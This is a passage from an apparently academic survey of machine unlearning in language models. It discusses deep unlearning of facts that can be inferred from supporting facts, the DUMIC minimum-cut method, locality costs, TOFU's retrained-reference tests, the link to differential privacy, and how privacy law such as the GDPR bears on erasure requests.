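In this illustration, a tester who looked only at the strongest clue would report 0.2 and might call the target forgotten. None of the benchmarks above uses that rule, but several have rules with a similar effect.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* gives each path the confidence of its weakest fact and averages the reduction over all paths. A path of three facts, each held with confidence 0.9, therefore gets 0.9, while multiplying the three confidences gives 0.73 if errors are independent. More importantly, an average doesn't grow with the number of paths, so ten paths at 0.2 score the same as one. A method that destroys nine of ten strong paths and leaves the last intact scores 0.9 out of 1, although the target can still be inferred from the last path.

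The judge in the YAGO test accounts only roughly for the number of paths. Its instructions assign a score of 5 to several confident paths and a 3 to one to three uncertain ones, but they don't cover ten uncertain paths that are all valid, as in the example. The judge never receives clues below the confidence threshold. When the researchers tightened the threshold, so that fewer uncertain facts counted, unlearning appeared more effective. They conclude that even facts a model holds with low confidence can reveal a target.

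The formula's weakness is that it assumes the clues are independent. If all ten come from one newspaper article, the model has probably kept or lost them together, so ten may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the true probability could be close to 0.2. It could also be higher than any simple sum suggests, as with the surname and birthplace clues described earlier. A careful tester would group clues by their likely source, combine the groups, and report a range.

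Removing only the most revealing clue does little to prevent recovery in a case like this. The probability of recovering the fact is still 0.87 with nine clues left and 0.67 with five. To bring it below one half, a developer would have to remove seven of the ten clues, even though each one alone fails four times out of five.

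## What removing the supporting facts costs

Locality is the extent to which unlearning preserves facts that are near the target but not needed to infer it. If the target fact is that Wyatt is Camila's child, then Wyatt's job and Xavier's birth year should survive. Locality is in tension with consistency because the facts that support a target are mixed in with facts that should survive. The supporting facts are also true and useful, and often about other people.

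Deep unlearning therefore causes two kinds of loss. The developer deliberately removes some facts, such as Xavier's marriage, and accidentally damages others, such as his birth year. Locality scores measure only the accidental damage. *GONE* keeps the conflict out of its test altogether by drawing retained facts from relations unrelated to the target. If the target is an award, the retained facts may include the winner's birthplace but nothing else about the award.

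### Choosing the facts by a minimum cut

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* proposes a way to keep the deliberate losses small, called Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC). DUMIC picks the facts to remove and leaves the removal to an ordinary method such as NPO. For the Flores target, it would work like this:

1. Ask the model for facts about Camila and collect the names it mentions. Add names that it leaves out but that its intermediate activations encode, which a technique called the Jacobian lens can turn into words.
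2. Ask the model whether and how Camila is connected to each name. Repeat from each connected name, up to a length limit. At the last step, ask only about a connection to Wyatt.
3. Have a language model read each chain that reaches Wyatt and judge, from the facts in the chain alone, whether they support the target. Keep a chain only if the original model also picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about each fact in it, with enough confidence.
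4. Join the remaining chains into a network, and find the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal leaves no route from Camila to Wyatt.
5. Unlearn those facts together with the target.

Suppose the search finds these six links, with invented confidences:

| Link | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.95 |
| Xavier's child is Wyatt | 0.80 |
| Xavier's child is Iris | 0.90 |
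| Iris's brother is Wyatt | 0.50 |
| Camila's sister is Dora | 0.60 |
| Dora's nephew is Wyatt | 0.70 |

Removing the marriage and the link between Camila and Dora closes every route, at a cost of 1.55. Keeping the marriage would mean closing the routes through Xavier separately, for a total cost of at least 1.90. Removing all six facts would cost 4.45. The cut includes the marriage, even though the model holds that fact most firmly, because two routes depend on it.

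Finding the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every kernel is hard in general, but it is easy when every kernel is a route between two points in a network. The set is then a minimum cut, whose size equals the largest flow between those points, and standard algorithms find it quickly even in very large networks.

DUMIC finds only supports that form a path from subject to object. Suppose a village has three mothers with one child each, and the model knows the children of every mother except Camila. The remaining child, Wyatt, must be Camila's, but the facts that show this mention neither of them, so DUMIC misses those facts. The search also records each link only in the direction it followed. It can find "Camila's husband is Xavier" and miss "Xavier's wife is Camila", which may survive for the reasons behind the reversal curse. The cut can also remove too much, because it blocks every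 route in the network, including routes that join parts of two valid chains into one that doesn't support the fact.

Confidence is a convenient measure of cost because the model supplies it. It plays the role of entrenchment in belief revision and has a similar weakness, because a fact the model holds with a confidence of 0.6 may matter more to Xavier than one it holds at 0.95.

### What the cut achieved

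The researchers built a reference graph of 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books. For each of two models, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They measured effectiveness with the path-averaging score described earlier, which counts a path as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong.

To measure locality, they sampled 30 facts within three links of each target's subject or object, leaving out the target and its supporting facts, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as before unlearning. Wei and colleagues used a similar measure. The table gives results for NPO with continued training on retained facts.

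| Model | Forget set | Facts in forget set | Effectiveness | Locality | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supports found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
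| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

Gemma's score of 0.999 mostly reflects damage to the model rather than deep unlearning. Each question has five options, so a model answering at random would match its earlier answer about a fifth of the time, and Gemma did so 19.6% of the time. As in the YAGO test, the score counts this general failure as success. In the extreme case, plain gradient ascent on all the supports gave Gemma an effectiveness of 1.000, with zero for both locality and reasoning.

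The cut did much better on Qwen, where it achieved most of the effectiveness of removing every support and kept locality at 0.891. On Gemma, it raised effectiveness by 0.196 but lowered locality by 0.082. In all ten combinations of model and unlearning method, it preserved more locality than removing every support, and it added only about 1.3 facts per target instead of more than five. On Gemma, though, reasoning test scores were lower with the cut than with targets alone under all five methods.

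One surviving path is enough to infer a target. On Qwen, the reference graph had 3,197 supporting paths for the 100 targets, an average of about 32 each. If each path broke independently with a probability of 0.883, all 32 would break about 2% of the time. Paths share facts and tend to break together, so the true rate should be higher, but the paper doesn't report how many targets had no path left.

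The cut may have done worse on Gemma partly because it can only block the paths that the search finds. The search kept 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, against 2,794 in the reference graph, and 2,618 on Qwen, against 3,197. Without the names recovered from the models' activations, it would have kept 828 on Gemma and 2,218 on Qwen. It found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, so a few targets had no supporting facts removed.

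The most informative test of this tradeoff controlled for the size of the forget set. The researchers enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, to match the set that included the cut, and trained on both for the same time. Under all five methods, including the cut raised effectiveness, by 0.033 to 0.167, and lowered locality, by 0.033 to 0.112. Only NPO with retain training, the method in the table, gained clearly more effectiveness than it lost in locality. Three others lost more than they gained, and the fifth gained and lost about equally.

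Effectiveness also fell as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, it was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that the search covered the later targets' supporting paths less well. Two hundred targets is very few for a developer handling requests from the public.

The choice of targets makes these results hard to apply to ordinary requests. The targets have many supporting paths, which makes them the hardest to protect, so a typical fact should need fewer supporting facts removed. But the targets also cluster around the main characters and probably support one another. One target may be a link in another's chain, which could explain why removing the targets alone broke so many paths on Qwen. Requests from unrelated people wouldn't overlap in this way.

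### Whether well-connected facts are harder to remove

Removing even a few facts may have substantial side effects if those facts are hard to remove. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* with invented contracts, each containing 20 details such as a signing date and an address. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the contracts and compared the unlearning of two of them. One was between companies with eight and seven contracts, and the other was between a company with eight contracts and a company with only that one.

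The deviation score combines forgetting and retention, and 0 is ideal. For Llama 2, under gradient ascent with continued training on retained contracts, the score was 65.6 for the well-connected contract and 29.4 for the other. The well-connected contract was harder to remove in 14 of 15 combinations of model and method, although most gaps were much smaller. The comparison covers only one pair of contracts.

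They then built three groups of ten companies, with 9, 21 and 45 contracts. Under gradient ascent, Llama 2's deviation score rose from 43.0 in the sparsest group to 57.6 in the densest. When they instead trained the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", the score hardly changed (22.1 and 23.0), perhaps because this training changes what the model writes more than what it stores.

Shah and colleagues found negative correlations instead after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs. Recall after this method fell from 0.13 to 0.04 when they rewrote questions to name more of the connected entities, and rose from 0.37 to 0.62 when they rewrote other questions to name fewer. They conclude that connections don't always protect a fact from unlearning. The positive correlation after unlearning with Who's Harry Potter is only weak evidence that connections ever protect facts,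 because the correlation was stronger before unlearning.

The two studies' results probably differ because only one study kept the connected facts. Qiu and colleagues removed one contract and kept its neighbours, so continued training on the neighbours could help to restore what they shared with it. Shah and colleagues removed a whole domain, and they explain their result by saying that each well-connected fact shared parameters with many other facts that were also being removed. If this is right, Xavier's marriage would be hard to remove for Camila's sake alone, because the model is still supposed to retain facts about his parents, his children and his work.

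### How far the damage spreads

Damage is usually worst close to the forget set. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages on ten topics, unlearned each set separately, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages on the same topic, and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, so the loss on other topics was nearly as large as the loss on other passages on the same topic. Gradient ascent has no retain term. NPO caused far less damage, but it also raised perplexity much less on the forgotten passages.

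Unlearning a fact can also damage unrelated facts of the same kind. When Qiu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget a sales contract, its recall fell to 0.77 on a sales contract between unrelated companies but only to 0.96 on an unrelated employment contract. The pattern reversed when they removed an employment contract. Removing facts about Camila's family could therefore damage what the model knows about unrelated families. Locality tests that sample facts near Camila would miss this damage.

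Some of this cost depends on how developers train the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia. For a varying share of the training, they let only a small group of parameters learn from biology articles, which separated biology from other subjects inside the model. They then unlearned biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much of the knowledge it was meant to keep as the most separated models did under two methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. The models had only 254 million parameters, and separating all of biology is much easier than separating one marriage from the rest of Xavier's life. A developer would also have to know before training what people will ask to remove.

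Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) try to repair the damage during unlearning. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, they found that the damage falls mostly on the retained examples closest to the forget set, so they train on those examples more often. This helps locality but, like NEDS, may also strengthen supporting facts such as Xavier's marriage. A developer who also wanted deep unlearning would first need to choose which supporting facts to remove and take them out of the retain set.

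Su and colleagues trained simple models to predict collateral damage before unlearning, mainly from how similar the forgotten text is to the text being tested. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best of these models explained about 70% of the variation in damage on a held-out topic. A developer could use such predictions instead of confidence to choose which supporting facts to remove, but they would first have to work for single facts.

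### Whether the cost is worth paying

The argument against deep unlearning is that it imposes losses on other people for a protection that may not hold. Xavier didn't ask the model to forget his marriage, and he may be worse off than if it had given no answer. Shah and colleagues found that after gradient ascent, models were more likely to invent answers to questions that named well-connected entities, so the model might name someone else as his wife. The losses grow with each request, and the protection still fails if one path to the deleted fact survives. Someone who accepts that Camila has a strong claim could still reject deep unlearning for these reasons.

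The reply is that this argument assumes the facts to remove are chosen poorly. A well-chosen cut removes one or two facts per target. On Qwen, under the most favourable method, it left locality only 0.057 lower than removing the targets alone did. Unlearning the targets alone also damages nearby facts, so part of the damage comes with any unlearning request.

The reply is right that the choice of facts matters, since removing every support caused more collateral damage in all ten comparisons. It is less convincing as a defence of the total damage. The locality score for each target leaves out that target's own supporting facts, so it does not count the loss of Xavier's marriage. Locality also falls under every method in the matched comparison, and the gains shrink as the number of targets grows.

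These results give some support for using a cut when a request is serious, the target has few supporting facts, and the model is the main place where people could find them, but not for using it on every request. For a case like Camila's, the developer should check each target separately after unlearning and count the paths that survive, because the average could be 0.883 even if her name were among the failures.

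## What a model retrained without the data would still infer

Wu and colleagues count unlearning as superficial if someone can still work out the target fact from what the model retains. But people might also be able to work it out from a model that had never seen the target fact, and under the most common definition, unlearning should produce a model that behaves like that one. On this view, Camila's request gives the developer no reason to remove the fact of Xavier's marriage, and deep unlearning removes true facts about other people to provide a protection that unlearning was never meant to provide.

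### The retrained reference model

The retrained reference model is the model that the same training procedure would produce without the forget set. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the training data and $\mathcal{S}$ the forget set, the original model is $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ and the reference is $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})$. Training involves random choices, such as the order of examples, so the reference is strictly a distribution over models.

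An unlearned model can match its reference and still answer some questions about the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that if the reference can answer a question by generalizing from other data, the unlearned model should answer it too. Unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

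A training example's memorization score is the probability that a model trained on all the data gets the example right, minus the probability that a model trained without that example gets it right.

Suppose models trained on everything name Wyatt as Camila's child 95% of the time. Models trained without the one document that states this still name him 60% of the time, because the remaining data includes whom Camila married and who Wyatt's father is. The score is the difference, 0.35, and the developer's obligation to Camila is to reduce the rate by that much. An unlearned model that names Wyatt 60% of the time fully meets the standard.

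### How TOFU tests for a match

Retraining a large model without the data just to check an unlearning method is impractical. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison practical by using facts that models learn in fine-tuning. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference in each case is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

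The comparison has two steps. The first gives each question about a forgotten author a truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average of }P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}\text{ over five wrong answers }\hat a}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the right genre for an author is historical fiction, a wrong answer might be the same sentence with romance as the genre. If the right answer has a length-corrected probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones average 0.05, the ratio is 0.25, so the model gives the right answer a clearly higher probability.

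The second step uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of truth ratios from the unlearned model with that from the reference. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test did not distinguish the two models.

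The test gives sensible results on known cases. Reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data gave p-values of 0.77 or more when compared with one another on forgotten authors. A Llama 2 model trained on all the data gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when compared with the 90% reference. When the researchers tried to remove two authors, none of their four unlearning methods reached 0.05. Some runs on larger forget sets scored well on the test, but those models were no longer usable.

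A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, which is more likely when there are few questions. Two authors supply 40 questions, and at the usual 5% level the test can then miss a gap between the two distributions as large as 0.30. With 400 questions the limit is about 0.10. Models that produce gibberish can also pass, because they assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore report forget quality alongside a measure of the model's remaining ability. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes significantly depending on whether the tester scores the original wording of an answer or a paraphrase.

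### Why invented authors hide the question

Maini and colleagues wanted full control over where each fact came from. They modelled the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and each forget request removes an author along with all 20 questions about them. GPT-4 wrote each profile separately, so the remaining profiles contain no marriage or sibling from which a model could infer anything about a removed author. A perfect score therefore doesn't show how a method would treat a fact that can be inferred from others, such as Xavier's marriage.

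If an unlearning request covered only part of an author's profile, the model could still infer some of what was removed. For example, a model that had lost an author's genre but kept the titles of her books could often guess the genre. Maini and colleagues call removing only part of a profile instance-level unlearning and leave it for future work.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's reference model, trained without any data on the forgotten authors, still correctly answered a considerable share of questions about them, including some that look hard to guess. The paper suggests this happens because the forgotten and retained profiles resemble each other. A model trained on 180 profiles from one template has learned what such answers usually look like. This is a good practical reason to test against a reference, since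 a tester would otherwise blame an unlearned model for lucky guesses that any similar model would make.

### The argument against deep unlearning

The case for leaving inferences alone has three premises:

- An unlearned model should behave like a model that never saw the forget set.
- Such a model could still infer the target from facts it retains.
- An unlearned model isn't at fault for doing what its reference would do.

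If all three hold, a user who infers the target from the unlearned model hasn't found a failure of unlearning.

What the retrained model would still infer depends on which documents are in the forget set. Suppose three training documents mention the Flores family. A blog post states that Wyatt is Camila's child, a wedding notice states that Camila married Xavier, and a bakery's website states that Wyatt is Xavier's son. Camila could make her request in three ways.

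| Request | Removed | Left in the training data | Does the target follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the blog post | Blog post | Wedding notice, bakery website | Yes, by the husband-and-father rule |
| Forget the fact wherever it is stated | Blog post | Wedding notice, bakery website | Yes, by the same rule |
| Forget everything about Camila | Blog post, wedding notice | Bakery website | No |

The first two requests have the same effect here because only one document states the fact. If a school newsletter also named Camila as Wyatt's mother, the first request would not remove the newsletter, and the reference model could recall the target from it. The second request would remove the newsletter too, but the model could still infer the target through Xavier.

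The third request happens to block the inference, because every route to the target in this small collection passes through a document that names Camila. But the wedding notice is also about Xavier, and a model retrained without it would not learn of his marriage or anything else that only the notice reports. A request about a person can also miss documents that use another name, such as Camila's pen name, C. F. Marlow.

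So the argument works against the claim that every request to forget a fact automatically covers its supporting facts. It is much weaker against someone who wants the supporting documents in the forget set from the start. If the developer puts the wedding notice there, the reference model can't make the inference, and an unlearned model that still names Wyatt fails the retrained standard. The two sides can share that standard and still disagree about what Camila's request covers.

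### The comparison with differential privacy

The formal version of the retrained standard borrows from differential privacy, the guarantee that Dwork proposed after giving up on preventing all disclosure. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearned model and $R$ is any set of possible models. Unlearning succeeds to within $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ if

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{U}\in R]+\delta$$

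and the same holds with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that nobody could reliably tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

Suppose the reference model names Wyatt 60% of the time, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. The two inequalities, applied to models that name Wyatt and to models that don't, then require the unlearned model to name him between about 56% and 64% of the time. A deeply unlearned model that named him 1% of the time would fail the test. So the formal standard requires the unlearned model to keep the inference unless the supporting documents are in the forget set.

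Differential privacy uses nearly the same inequality, but compares training runs on two datasets that differ in one record. Both guarantees limit only what a person's own record adds, not what other people's records reveal, which is why deleting Terry Gross's record wouldn't have hidden her height. Someone who accepts this limit in differential privacy has a reason to accept it in unlearning. The marriage and the baker's father are in records that would exist without the blog post.

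Differential privacy limits in advance what training can learn from any record, while unlearning acts afterwards on the records that someone names. If training was differentially private, the original model is already close to one retrained without a given record, so the developer can meet a request about one record by doing nothing. The guarantee weakens as a request covers more records (for pure differential privacy, k records multiply ε by k). A model trained this way with a small ε also learns very little from any fact that occurs in a single record. The retrained standard lets the model learn such facts fully and lose them later, which is more useful but much harder to check. Maini and colleagues note that testing the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition would mean training many models, which isn't feasible for large language models.

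### Would the reference model make the inference?

The second premise is clearly true in the sense that a user can ask the reference model for both supporting facts and combine them. It is much less certain that the model would name Wyatt by itself, since models often fail to combine two facts they have learned.

The best-known evidence that models can infer withheld facts comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which investigated whether a model could recover dangerous knowledge that developers had censored from its training data. The researchers call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring latent information from many training documents and using it when none of them is in the prompt.

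In the main experiment, the researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements, about 5,000 per city, that gave distances and directions from the coded cities to known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no single statement revealed much about a coded city's identity, and the researchers added noise to the distances. When asked which city a code name referred to, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. Also without written reasoning, they gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

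The models seem to have made the inference during training rather than when they answered. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed at the task. (They didn't let it reason in writing, which would probably have helped.)

Four other tasks gave mixed results:

- After training only on individual coin flips, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models gave probabilities that revealed whether their coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.
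- Models trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write the function's definition, but struggled with more complicated ones.
- On a logic puzzle in which models had to infer hidden values of 0 or 1 from sums, GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80%.
- When the data came from two unnamed functions mixed together, models did better than the baseline but poorly overall.

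GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. The researchers think the ability may improve with scale, though the two models could differ in other ways.

Camila's case differs from these experiments in two ways. The models had thousands of consistent clues about each city, in data made for the purpose, whereas the reference model would have two documents among billions. The inference was also different, because the models matched a code name to a city they already knew well, which is more like discovering that Marlow is Camila than working out who her son is. According to the paper, models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, because those would need much more complex reasoning.

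Later work points the same way, but the results also depend on the model. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about invented chatbots in earlier training to infer which chatbot had produced later examples, while GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. This is a little closer to the Flores case because the model had to apply stated facts to new evidence. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could report that they were risky after being fine-tuned to choose the risky option. Models stronger than any in these experiments now exist, so the failures are weak evidence about what a reference model trained today would infer.

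The retained documents therefore account for an unlearned model's leak only up to the rate at which its own reference gives the same answer. If the reference names Wyatt 5% of the time and the unlearned model does so 50% of the time, the retained documents explain only a small part of the leak. With invented families, a researcher could measure the reference's rate by fine-tuning a model on every fact except the target, asking for the target in several wordings, and using the result as the baseline for each unlearning method.

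A second consequence is that as models get better at combining facts, the reference model will infer more, and an unlearned model may reveal more while still meeting the standard. Camila could make the same request for two successive models and get less protection from the newer one.

### Which reference model?

The first premise requires a definite model to imitate. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) challenges this for models trained in stages, as most language models now are. For example, a developer might teach a model to follow instructions and later train it on maths. Training on the same data in a different order produces a different model, and an unlearning method that uses only the current model and the forget set has no information about the order.

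Their theorem concerns linear regression. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, then undergo the same gradient ascent on the forget set. If $\Delta\theta_0$ is the difference between their parameters at the start, then after t steps the difference is

$$\Delta\theta_t=\left(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\right)^{t}\Delta\theta_0$$

where $X_U$ holds the k forget examples, $\eta$ is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the part of the difference that the forget examples can detect by a factor greater than 1, so the models' predictions move apart exponentially. Eventually they can't both be close to a single reference.

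The theorem holds in a weaker form even if each model gets its own reference, retrained in that model's order, to account for any effect of order. The distance between the two references is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one model must still end up far from its reference. But that takes more steps, and people rarely run gradient ascent for long because it wrecks the model.

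Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether order matters within a few steps. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, maths problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO. For the two largest models, the change in maths accuracy after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The outcome therefore depends on training order, but the experiments don't show which order brings a model closest to its own reference, because they only measured how far the models moved apart from each other.

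In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was also slowest when it came straight after learning. Tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts and unlearn them immediately, as Wu and colleagues and TOFU do, may therefore overstate how hard it is to remove facts the model learned several stages earlier.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They trained six models, each with the data in a different order, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two compliant wordings. In four models, only that wording became unlikely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the other two, both wordings became unlikely, which they call deep forgetting. This does not test deep unlearning in Wu and colleagues' sense, which concerns supporting facts rather than restatements.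 The experiment is small, but it suggests that part of one method's apparent advantage over another on paraphrases may come from how its test model was trained.

These results apply only to methods that use the forget set alone. They do not cover methods that continue training on retained data or methods whose developers know how the model was trained.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that the target can be out of reach even when order plays no role. Suppose a learner looks for the point above which numbers count as positive, and stores only the smallest positive example. It stores 5 whether the positive examples are 5, 6 and 20 or 5, 19 and 20. After forgetting 5, it should store 6 in the first case and 19 in the second, but the unlearning method has the same information in both. The researchers prove that if N datasets give identical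 models but widely separated references, the mismatch ε must be at least roughly log N for any method that leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget. They define ε with Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions.

A learner can avoid the problem by keeping more information about its data. With n training examples from a domain of N possible ones, this kind of learner keeps about log(N/n) bits in ordinary training. To support any request to delete up to m examples, it must keep on the order of m times as many. A model built to support deletion requests may therefore have to store more about its data than it otherwise would, which is awkward for privacy.

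The threshold learner is far simpler than a language model, but a similar gap could plausibly arise in one. Suppose a model names Wyatt 95% of the time, and the developer has only the model and the blog post. If the training data also included the school newsletter, the reference would name Wyatt almost as often. If it included neither the newsletter nor any other supporting documents, the reference might name him 2% of the time. A developer who doesn't check the training data can't tell which result to aim for. They also can't show that the reference would have a particular leak too, so Camila would have to take that defence on trust.

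### Requests that name knowledge

Some researchers think unlearning requests shouldn't specify data at all. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, point out that regulators, companies and ordinary users can't see what a large model was trained on and can say only what they want it not to know or do. In the paper's example, a car maker wants an image-recognition system to stop identifying a discontinued model but still recognize it as a car. The developer collects example pictures and has no access to the original training set. In Tan and Gong's comparison, the ideal result of a request to remove data is a retrained model, while a request to remove knowledge has no such ideal.

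This describes Camila's request better than the retrained standard does, because she asked about a fact and had probably never heard of the blog post. Without that standard as a reference, though, it is unclear how much the developer should remove. Tan and Gong list this as an open problem, giving the example of a request to forget a public figure, which doesn't specify whether the model should also forget what that person did. They keep the older approach for people who withdraw permission to use their data.

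Triantafillou and colleagues take a middle position. They call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The ideal result of unlearning is a model retrained without any example of the concept, even if the developer's forget set contains only a few. This still gives a definite model to compare against, although they concede that listing every example may be impossible in practice. The definition also doesn't by itself require deep unlearning. If the concept is the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, its examples are the documents that state the fact, which is the second request in the table. The wedding notice counts only if the concept includes evidence for the fact.

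Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) most strongly challenge the third premise in *UnUnlearning*. They argue that when the aim is to stop a model from doing something harmful, matching the reference isn't enough, because the reference may be able to do it too. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can describe a big striped cat in the prompt, give it a name, and get the model to reason about tigers. Removing "striped" would prevent this but damage what the model knows about zebras. The researchers conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

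They explicitly exclude requests made for privacy, and half of their argument doesn't apply to those requests. If a user's prompt already states that Wyatt is Camila's child, the model reveals nothing by repeating it. But a user may know only that Camila married Xavier. The model then supplies the missing fact from the bakery's website, and it would do so just as readily if it had never been trained on the blog post.

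## Whether privacy, copyright and hazard removal need different standards

Shumailov and colleagues left privacy requests out of their argument, which suggests that how much a model should forget depends on the reason for the request. Camila wants to keep a family relationship private, a publisher wants a model to stop reproducing its books, and a safety team wants it to stop helping people make weapons. All three might ask for the same unlearning method, but a surviving paraphrase or supporting fact would matter to each for a different reason.

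### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two goals that researchers often treat as one. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes the model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content.

They also distinguish three kinds of information that a request might target. Observed information appears explicitly in the training data. Latent information doesn't appear there but can be derived from the trained model. For example, if the training data states that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the latent information is that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This may be false, since he could attend by video. Higher-order concepts are more complex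 combinations of information, such as an artistic style or the ability to reason about chemistry.

A developer can remove observed information by taking its document out of the training set and retraining, but latent information has no such document. In the Flores family, deleting the blog post and retraining turns the target from an observed fact into a latent one. Deep unlearning also requires that the target not be latent.

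Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs cannot substitute for each other. A model retrained without a phone number might still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like, and a model that never outputs the number may still contain it. They class both NPO and model editing as suppression because these methods change a model that has already learned from the data.

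This classification sorts methods by what they guarantee, so a method without any guarantee may still destroy some information. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained, for example, could barely recover hazardous knowledge from the activations of their unlearned model. The distinction still helps in deciding what a request requires. Only removal meets the objection of someone who doesn't want a developer using their data, while suppression may satisfy someone who objects to what the model tells people.

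### Privacy

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right to the erasure of personal data "concerning him or her" if one of several grounds applies. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists grounds that include unlawful processing, data that the holder no longer needs, and withdrawn consent where no other lawful basis exists. Exceptions include some research and data that the holder must keep by law.

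Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is identified or identifiable, whether directly or indirectly. The definition covers information rather than wording, so it clearly includes restatements. It also includes information given under an alias, since the regulation's introductory recitals treat data under a pseudonym as personal if additional information could link it to someone. By the same reasoning, the sentence about C. F. Marlow's son is Camila's personal data, even if the model has never connected the two names.

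Many facts that follow from a deleted fact also meet the definition of personal data. "Camila's son is a baker" relates to Camila whether the model inferred it or learned it from the newspaper. Camila could therefore ask for the newspaper article to be removed too, if she has a legal ground, but a request about Wyatt's name doesn't automatically cover it.

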